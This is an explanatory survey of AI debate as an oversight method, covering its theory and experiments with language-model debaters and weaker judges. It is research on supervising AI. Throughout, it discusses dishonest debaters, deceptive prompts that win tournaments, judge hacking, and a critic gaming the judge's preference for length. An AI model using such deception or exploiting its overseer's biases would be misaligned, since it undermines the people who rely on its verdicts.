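# AI debate as oversight: does it work when the debaters are equally capable?

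## How AI debate works and where equal ability enters

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue against each other over a question, and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They meant it mainly for training. The winner of each debate gets a reward and the loser a penalty, so over many debates the systems learn whatever strategy wins, and the hope is that the winning strategy is to tell the truth.

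Many AI models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's outputs and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. This fails when the raters cannot tell a good output from a bad one. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the capability gap between system and overseer widens, so they do not want to rely on human overseers alone. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and debate is one of several proposals for using AI systems to help with it.

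Descriptions of debate usually specify that the debaters are equally capable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) refers to "two equally capable AIs", and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines the method the same way. Equally capable here means about equally good at finding the answer and at arguing for it.

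### Judging a dispute instead of an answer

Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to illustrate how a contest between two copies of an AI could help a less skilled judge. If AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any person, recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether the move is good, because evaluating it takes roughly as much skill as finding it. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply it finds, and the two copies can alternate moves until the game ends. The novice can then judge the result by counting the score, which may take very little skill.

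In their proposal, the debate runs in ordinary language. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. Nobody assigns them sides, so they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The judge might be told, for example, to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so they have no reason to cover for each other. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use only the opening answer. To save human time, the proposal also allows a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most of the debates.

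Both debaters can be the same model. In self-play, a system trains by competing against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero did. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) turn a judge's verdict into a training reward. One model writes solutions to mathematics problems and, under a different prompt, critiques them. A weaker judge model votes eight times on whether a solution is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, and both rewards update the same model.

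### One debate, from question to crux

Irving and colleagues give an example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer to the judge. Alice takes the lead by pointing out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she resigns and Bob wins.

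A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover beaches, February temperatures and many other factors. The debate followed a single line of argument down to how long a passport takes, which the judge could assess. The debaters chose that line, and each had reason to choose the one where the other was weakest. If Alice had known a better objection to Bali, she would have used it, so the judge can treat one line of argument as evidence about the lines nobody mentioned. For the same reason, a debater who changes her answer midway loses. If Alice drops Alaska for Hawaii, she has conceded that Bali beat her opening answer.

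The inference depends on Alice's skill as a debater. If she is a poor one, her silence about other flaws in Bali shows only that she did not find them.

### Lying and refuting lies

The proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that only the debaters can see. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat and marks a small rectangle around its green eye. Bob, who claims it shows a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new claim Bob makes to defend the lie gives Alice something else to check, until they disagree about a single pixel, which she reveals to the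 judge.

Irving and colleagues stress that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own).

### The complexity result

Counting prime numbers illustrates the argument with no role for rhetoric. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims 78,499. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but cannot do the whole count. Alice must state how many of her primes lie below 500,000 and how many lie above. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, which add up to one less than her claim, so at least one of her figures must be wrong. Bob names a half that contains an error, Alice splits that half again, and after about twenty halvings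 they disagree about a single number. The judge can then test that number to find out who lied. If Alice had given the true total, she could have answered every challenge truthfully, and Bob could not have won.

The general result concerns a polynomial-time judge, whose working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. With one adviser who supplies an answer and the evidence for it, the judge can also settle the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found, as with a completed sudoku. Irving and colleagues prove that with two debaters, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right verdict if the debaters play optimally and the number of turns can also grow polynomially. PSPACE contains everything a computer can work out with a polynomial amount of memory,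 even if the work takes exponentially long. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

The judge does not need to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the number of bits a judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. For a function that a circuit of a million logic gates can compute, their bound is about 23 bits.

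Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The judge in the theorem also applies a fixed test without error, which no human judge does.

### Optimal play needs an able opponent

The condition of "optimal play" assumes that the debaters are about equally capable. In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins only if he can tell which half contains the error, which requires him to count primes about as well as Alice can. If he can count only within ranges of about a thousand numbers, he has to guess at each of the first ten halvings. One wrong guess sends the debate into a range that Alice counted correctly, where she can defend every figure truthfully, and her false total stands. Bob's chance of guessing right all ten times is about one in a thousand. The debate can therefore fail because one debater is too weak,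 even when the judge makes no mistake.

Irving and colleagues say the debaters have to be approximately matched, because a debater who is too strong may tell lies that the other cannot refute. They propose self-play, since two copies of one model have the same abilities. The theorem requires more than equal ability, though, because two debaters who are equally bad at counting primes cannot expose each other's false claims. Training is supposed to make both debaters good as well as equal, but Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged.

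In some protocols, the honest debater can win with less ability than its opponent, as long as it has enough. The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this leaves open whether a dishonest debater gains an edge once computation is limited. They designed debates in which an honest debater working in polynomial time has a winning strategy even against a dishonest one with unlimited time. In these debates, the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that careful human analysis could have checked. Obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, are a further difficulty.

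### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

"Stronger" and "weaker" can refer to three different comparisons in a debate, and an experiment can close one gap while leaving the others wide.

Matching the debaters' capabilities removes only the gap between the two debaters. Experimenters do this by having copies of one model debate each other. To create a gap, they use cross-play, in which different models, or different versions of one model, argue against each other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used both methods in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They ranked 20 debaters in a cross-play tournament, then had debaters argue against copies of themselves to measure how often the judge chose correctly.

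Debate is designed for a judge who is less capable than the debaters, since nobody needs a debate about a question the judge can answer unaided. This gap in ability can be large even when the debaters are equally capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports one pairing in which the debater model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on its own, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

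When the judge is weak, a debater can win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. Carro and colleagues say that advanced systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases. An equally capable opponent does not remove this danger, because pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also emphasises this limit.

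The rules of a debate can give one role an advantage even when the same model plays both. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two debaters argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns revealing single pixels to a judge who could not see the rest. Both debaters used the same search procedure, so they were equally skilled. In the version with four pixels and a liar who could change its claim during the game, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second.

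Kenton and colleagues found a different role advantage in their 2026 training runs. The critic's output kept getting longer, and because the judge favoured length, the critic soon won on almost all prompts, even though one model played both roles. Limits of up to 150 words per critique restored the balance. Irving and colleagues suggest countering an advantage from speaking order with simultaneous statements, or with two debates in opposite orders. Carro and colleagues have their debaters speak simultaneously and swap the order in which the judge sees the arguments.

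### The gap between debaters in numbers

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, turn wins and losses into a score of playing strength, and the difference between two scores predicts who will win. Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. If the difference between those two ratings is the same for every debater, their formula reduces to this chance that the honest side wins:

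P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(T + D)/400))

T is the truth advantage, the number of rating points that defending the correct answer is worth when skill is equal. D is the honest side's lead in skill, which is negative when the liar is the stronger debater. The figures below are hypothetical and use T = 100.

| Debaters | D | T + D | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0 | 100 | 64% |
| Liar stronger by 200 points | −200 | −100 | 36% |
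| Honest side stronger by 200 points | 200 | 300 | 85% |
| Chance decides who is stronger by 200 points | ±200 | −100 or 300 | about 60% |

The liar is more likely to win than the honest debater once its lead in skill exceeds T. If chance decides which side gets the stronger debater, the mismatch lowers the judge's accuracy by only four percentage points on average here, and by about nine if the gap is 400 points. But that average combines debates in which the judge is usually right with debates in which the judge is usually wrong, and a judge who cannot tell which debater is stronger cannot tell which verdicts to trust.

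Matching the debaters' ability sets D to zero but doesn't change T. If T is also zero, the two debaters are equally likely to win. If T is negative, perhaps because the judge is biased toward the wrong answer, the dishonest debater wins most of the time. The formula therefore includes the judge's weaknesses in T, but an advantage from speaking second would need a separate term.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

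Experimenters test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge for one answer. In many versions, the judge can ask the consultant questions. The experimenter usually assigns the answer, and makes it the correct one half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) intended this even split to simulate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the human raters cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If the same judge does better with two debaters than with one consultant, the opponent probably helped.

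Comparing debate with consultancy favors debate, because a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time lowers the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline. They also had the judge answer without AI help, and debate can beat consultancy but still fail to beat this second baseline. Elasky and colleagues instead used a consultant that works out its own solution and argues for it, so it never has to defend an assigned answer. This setup differs from debate mainly in having no critic.

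## Two copies of one model argue over a text the judge cannot read

To test debate, experimenters need a judge who knows less than the debaters and an answer key to check the verdicts against. A series of experiments that began in 2022 gets both from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The experiments mostly use its science-fiction stories, which run to about 5,000 words. The debaters can read the story, while the judge usually sees only the question, two candidate answers and whatever the debaters write. Since the judge's only disadvantage is not having read the story, one model can play both debaters and the judge.

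In the subset of questions that most of these experiments use, most people who had 45 seconds with the story chose a wrong answer, and everyone who had unlimited time chose the right one. Each question comes with four answers. The experimenters keep the correct answer and the wrong one that readers found most tempting, and assign one to each debater.

In most versions, software also compares each quotation with the story and marks word-for-word matches for the judge. A debater can still quote a misleading passage, but it can't pass off an invented one as genuine if the judge pays attention to the marks.

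Khan and colleagues published a debate about a story in which a girl called Teena goes on a hike with her neighbour Eddie. The correct answer was that the two look for uranium, find nothing and eat lunch, and the wrong answer was that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the way. The debater defending the wrong answer quoted a real passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. Its opponent replied that this conversation took place at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is. The judge, who had read only the quoted parts of the story, assigned 85% probability to the correct answer. A consultant arguing without an opponent could have quoted convincingly for either answer.

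### The first tests, with human debaters

The series began with two negative results. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. Both sides came from the same pool, so they were roughly matched, though nobody measured each writer's skill.

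The 194 judges could look at the story, but only for 90 seconds. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw both the excerpts and the arguments. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments. In a follow-up survey, judges who said they had read the excerpts had been more accurate than those who had not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference.

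The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so no one had pointed out the flaws in the misleading ones. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns to work. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a round of counter-arguments, but judges still performed about the same with arguments as without them.

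The first positive result came a year later, from more skilled debaters who had more space to argue. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates from the university's debate team. The participants took turns as debaters and judges. The two debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then replied in turn. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. With these limits, a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

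The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Raising that probability from 80% to 90% added 0.17 points, slightly more than the penalty for three extra rounds. This scoring rule rewarded judges for reporting what they believed and for stopping once further argument was unlikely to change it.

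Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and in 74% of consultancies with a human consultant. The debates were also shorter, at 68% of the length of the consultancies. Judges' opening probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so guessing from the question can't explain much of their accuracy.

The comparison is imperfect because Michael and colleagues added consultancy only in June 2023, four months into data collection. It is also hard to tell which change from the 2022 studies mattered, since the debaters were better and had more rounds, and the judges could question them and could not look anything up.

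The same study tried GPT-4 in both debating roles, still with human judges. The debaters were exactly matched, and debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that their prompts had failed to bring out its abilities. The errors in the human debates also suggested that skill mattered, since in 46% of those errors the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

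### How Khan and colleagues measured the truth advantage

If skill matters, the experiment needs debaters of many different skill levels and a way to rank them. The ranking must also separate a debater's persuasiveness from the advantage of being right. Khan and colleagues did this in five steps.

They first built 20 debaters from four 2023 language models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They strengthened many of these with best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes N versions of an argument (up to 32) and another model, which has not seen the story, picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. Other debaters revised their arguments after reading a critique.

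The 20 debaters then met in a four-round cross-play tournament, with opponents of similar standing paired in each round. That made 40 matches of 291 questions each. Every pair argued each question twice, swapping answers the second time, because some answers are easier to defend than others. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript with the debaters in both orders because it tended to favour the answer in a certain position.

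Khan and colleagues computed an Elo rating for each debater by finding the set of ratings that best reproduced all the win rates. They set Claude 2.1 without any strengthening at zero. Averaged over three judge models, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling scored 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same sampling scored −60, a gap that predicts the stronger debater will win about 76% of the time. These steps don't require an answer key, so a developer could use them to rank debaters on questions that nobody can answer.

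In the fourth step, Khan and colleagues used the answer key to calculate each debater's truth advantage, which is its rating on correct answers minus its rating on incorrect ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

Finally, the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions and counted how often the judge was right. Because the two copies are equally skilled, the judge's accuracy depends only on the truth advantage. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to an advantage of about 70 points. With the strongest debaters, a model judge reached 75.6%, which corresponds to about 196 points.

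In one tournament pairing with a large gap in skill, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 sampling won only 18.1% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32. It defended the correct answer in half of them, so even if all its wins came from that half, it won only 36.2% of the debates in which it was right. The judge therefore chose the wrong answer in at least 63.8% of those debates, which is worse than chance.

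### Why the advantage grew with skill

Better debaters would not necessarily help the judge, because best-of-N sampling selects for persuasion on both sides and so improves the liar's arguments too. If both sides had gained equally, the debaters' ratings would have risen but the judge's accuracy would not have changed.

The most likely reason is that the story holds better evidence for the correct answer, and finding it takes skill. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and longer ones, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. Khan and colleagues also read every debate in which a human judge had chosen wrongly. In 67% of them, the honest debater had picked poor quotations, and in 26% it had not properly answered its opponent. A better debater would make these mistakes less often. A better dishonest debater also searches the story more thoroughly, but the story holds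 less evidence for the wrong answer.

One of the failed debates was about a story in which two visitors to Earth tell each other what they do. Paul is looking for meat, and the other is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The judge had to decide what Paul was doing. The honest debater quoted the line about meat in all three rounds but never showed who had spoken it. Its opponent claimed that Paul was the one who spoke about the tourists. The judge leaned towards the wrong answer, with 55% confidence. The honest debater could have settled the dispute by quoting the next line of the story, in which Paul complains that wars could spoil a lot of good meat.

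A less encouraging explanation for the high accuracy is that developers train these models to be honest, and the models often conceded when Khan and colleagues told them to defend a wrong answer. A concession makes the judge's choice easy. To reduce concessions, Khan and colleagues revised their prompts and chose among them by how often the debater won, since a debater that concedes loses. They also gave both sides the same instructions, so neither side's prompt told it that it was wrong. They still caution that the result may not hold for models inclined to deceive.

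The consultancy results make it less likely that the models were simply unable to argue for falsehoods. When Khan and colleagues applied the same best-of-N sampling to lone consultants, those with wrong answers became more persuasive by a larger margin than those with correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell as the consultants improved. This suggests that the models could learn to mislead, and that this hurt the judge's accuracy more when nobody argued the other side.

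In the main runs, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates. This may also have helped, because the sampling optimised the arguments directly for this judge. When another model selected the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was lower and the link between debater skill and judge accuracy was weaker. But Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were also more accurate with stronger debaters when they judged the debates from the main runs.

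### Weak pairs and strong pairs

For the strongest setup, with copies of GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16 sampling, the judges' accuracy was as follows.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

The last human figure is an estimate that comes from the people who checked the QuALITY questions. Khan and colleagues expect a slightly higher figure for the questions they selected.

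They also gave human judges debates between weaker pairs, two copies of Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60). Both pairs were as evenly matched as the GPT-4-Turbo pair. Judges were less accurate on these debates than in any experiment with GPT-4 models, where accuracy in debates without judge questions ranged from 86% to 92%. Accuracy depended on how well the debaters argued, not just on whether they were evenly matched.

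The relationship was uneven, though. Human judges did about equally well with the two weak pairs, even though the rating gap between those pairs was larger than the gap between the Claude pair and the GPT-4-Turbo pair. The ratings came from model judges, and people are apparently persuaded by different things.

This fits Michael and colleagues' study, where debate helped when skilled people argued but not when copies of GPT-4 did. However, one of Khan and colleagues' early trials makes it doubtful that GPT-4 was simply too weak. That trial also used the long-context version of GPT-4, without best-of-N sampling or critiques, and debate beat consultancy with human judges. The two groups used different prompts, rules and questions, any of which could explain why only one found a benefit with GPT-4 debaters.

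Another problem with comparing different models is that they may differ in more than skill. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael came closer to changing only skill. They trained one small model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, to win debates against itself. At each stage of training, they measured the model's win rate against its other versions and then had it debate a copy of itself.

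The judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher after the debaters were trained. The gain is small but very unlikely to be chance (p < 10⁻⁶). The training rewarded each debater according to the judge's confidence in its side, and did not use the correct answers. Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic had attempted to train debaters in 2023, without a significant increase in accuracy. When Arnesen and colleagues trained the same model as a lone consultant, greater persuasiveness did not come with greater judge accuracy.

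Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, after training it further on human verdicts. Before that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The judge was also a stronger model than the debaters. The experiment therefore shows that training helps a judge who lacks the text, but not whether it would help a judge who reasons less well than the debaters.

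All of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. In a more recent study in the same setting, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) changed the debaters' strategy but not the models. They wrote 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception, and ran tournaments in which the same model argued under each prompt. After each tournament, they removed the lower-rated half of the prompts, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

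Prompts with higher ratings again led to more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure comes from one run with a seven-billion-parameter model and only ten questions. In one of the seven families, Reedi and colleagues also deliberately kept the worst prompts instead of the best, which probably makes the correlation look stronger than it would if every family had kept its best prompts.

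Reedi and colleagues mainly compared prompts rated on beating their opponents with pairs of prompts that shared a rating for helping the judge find the correct answer. They report that the prompts selected for winning did at least as well on new questions, and that the gap between their accuracy on old and new questions was up to 13.94% smaller. This supports the idea that a developer can optimise for winning without an answer key and still get accurate verdicts.

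In a larger run with 100 questions, however, the rationality prompts led for most of the tournament, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. Each prompt family is named for the style of argument it calls for, and a debater can also use a deceptive style to defend a correct answer. Still, with this small model, more competition did not make honest argument the most successful style.

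### How much of the gain comes from revealing hidden evidence

Debaters in this setting can help the judge by revealing parts of a story that the judge cannot see and by finding faults in each other's arguments. Only the fault-finding would also help a judge who already has all the evidence but struggles to evaluate it.

Several results suggest that debate helps judges mainly by revealing evidence. In the 2022 single-turn study, excerpts helped the judges but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues compared debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The model judge was most accurate with only quotations and least accurate with only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations made the liar more persuasive. Human judges seem to have worked in a similar way, since 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

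More rounds of debate did not help either. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge dropped significantly after the second. Debaters have to respond to each other from the second round on, so accuracy should rise after the first round if rebuttal were the main benefit. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds, to leave room for a critique and a reply.

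Arnesen and colleagues isolated rebuttal more directly with a condition they call double consultancy. Two copies of the consultant argue for opposite answers, and the judge reads both cases side by side, but neither copy sees the other's case. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so most of the benefit of a second advocate came from giving the judge a second case to compare with the first. But debate improved as the debaters became more skilled, while double consultancy did not improve as the consultants became more persuasive. Rebuttal may therefore matter more among better debaters, although the debaters and consultants were also trained differently.

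The opponent is still necessary, because a consultant who defends a wrong answer has no reason to quote the passage that disproves it. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from the consultant. Asking questions seldom fixed this, because a judge who hears of no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is withholding it. An opponent who can read the same story has a reason to reveal that evidence. The opponent must be skilled enough to find the passage, which is a narrower requirement than being able to refute any false argument.

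The benefit also depends on the check on quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not find out. Even with the check, the model judge trusted invented quotations as much as verified ones until they rewrote their early instructions. Part of the truth advantage they measured therefore comes from rules that make one kind of lie easy to detect. Some questions also do not depend on a single passage, and in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

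A model judge with the full story was right 92.5% of the time, against 75.6% for one given a debate instead. Khan and colleagues calculate that debate closes about 60% of the gap between a judge who has only the question and one who has the whole story. Debate is useful when the judge has no access to the text or no time to read it, but a judge who could read it would do better without the debaters.

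The harder case is a judge who has all the information but still cannot work out the answer. Khan and colleagues ran a test in which they hid nothing from the judge and used GPT-4 for both debaters and the judge. Debate did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on nine of ten benchmarks. Later experiments, including those of Elasky and colleagues, use a judge who is weaker than the debaters at the task itself.

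## Equal debaters when the judge can see the whole problem

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. In six of them, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a much weaker model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but its results were mixed when compared with a judge answering alone. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than without one, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged copies of itself, much as GPT-4 had in Khan and colleagues' test. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the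 debaters it judged. Each of these debates was between two copies of the same model, so a difference in the debaters' ability cannot explain why some judges did better and others did worse.

The debaters' skill also mattered less than it did when the text was hidden from the judge. Every debater was better at defending correct answers than incorrect ones, but on these tasks that advantage did not clearly grow with skill.

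Kenton and colleagues also tried a version in which one debater defended the answer it would have given anyway and the other had to oppose it. Judges were much better at noticing wrong answers in these debates, and somewhat worse at accepting right ones, than when they heard only a consultant arguing for its own answer. The opponent has to object even when the answer is correct, and some judges will believe the objection.

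### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues dropped the requirement that the critic object. In their May 2026 experiments, one strong model plays both a proposer, who writes a solution, and a critic, who reads it and decides whether to agree. Each then gives two speeches, with both writing at the same time in each round. A weaker model from the same family reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct.

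The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a correct program must pass a set of hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. The judge sees the whole problem and solution. Its only disadvantage is being worse than the debaters at this kind of problem, as its solve rate shows.

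| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

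The gains are in points of macro-F1, which penalises a judge for giving every solution the same verdict. It scores the judge's "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts separately and averages the two scores. Each score combines precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) with recall (the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it). If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all is 60% accurate without distinguishing good solutions from bad ones. It scores 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

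The three large gains are statistically significant, but the estimates from the 120 puzzles are imprecise. For the Opus pairing, the 95% interval runs from 6 to 26 points. The two small gains are compatible with no effect. Elasky and colleagues estimate that their tests could reliably detect a gain of about three points for gpt-oss and about five for the smaller Qwen pairing, so the tests may have missed smaller benefits.

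In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail or a grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule.

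The Opus judge had the opposite weakness. When it saw only a solution, it tended to reject correct answers to puzzles it could not solve itself. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance rate for correct solutions by 33 percentage points, but also raised its acceptance rate for wrong ones by 8.5 points.

### Why a match between the debaters is not enough

Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

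In the three pairings with large gains, the critic's decisions to agree or disagree scored clearly higher than the verdicts of a judge who saw only the solution. With gpt-oss, the critic scored slightly lower than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it scored only 0.7 points higher.

Only the Qwen judge gained from debate, even though the gap in solve rates between debater and judge was similar for both pairs. The larger Qwen debater solves 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, and the gpt-oss debater solves 8.7 points more. The gpt-oss judge was already good at assessing solutions, with a macro-F1 of 0.79 on the solution alone, compared with 0.66 for the Qwen judge.

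Being better at checking solutions than at finding them also isn't enough to make a critic useful. All the debater models had this advantage, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but classifying solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. But the judge can have the same advantage, and then the critic adds little information.

In all five pairings the proposer and the critic were the same model, and so equally capable, yet the benefit ranged from nothing to almost 16 points. Matching the debaters prevents one from overpowering the other, but it does not ensure that either knows something the judge would otherwise miss.

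The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Elasky and colleagues changed only the judge, replacing the 35B model with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as both debaters. The score with debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, while the score with consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge could find on its own most of the errors that the weaker judge had needed the critic to point out.

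Part of the 14-point gain also came from the wording of the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example for itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the 35B judge did better with consultancy and about the same with debate, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. They treat the lower figure as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. With the simpler prompt and the larger judge, the gain fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. But the gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in a readable format.

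### Whether the judge checks the critic or copies it

There is weaker evidence that the judge must check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of the correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, the judge did so in 91% to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. With a critic present, these two judges tended to summarise each side's claims.

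The critic also had no useful lead over the judge in these two pairings, so five pairings cannot show which of the two problems caused the failure, or whether both did. Elasky and colleagues therefore call their condition a hypothesis.

Later figures also cast doubt on how independent the successful judges were. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that, for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The paper concludes that the judge was probably just accepting the critic's opinion, even though it was prompted to verify the solution. Some of the drop occurs because the problems the critic gets wrong are also harder for the judge. But a judge can also write out its own check and still be led to the critic's conclusion.

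In the three successful pairings, judges who had read the critique scored within three points of the critic. A developer who ignored the judge and adopted the critic's opinion would have got labels of about the same quality. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might be dishonest, but the critics in these experiments had no incentive to be. The results show that a weak judge can use an able critic that tries to be accurate, but not that it would resist an equally able critic that tries to mislead it.

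### One critique does most of the work

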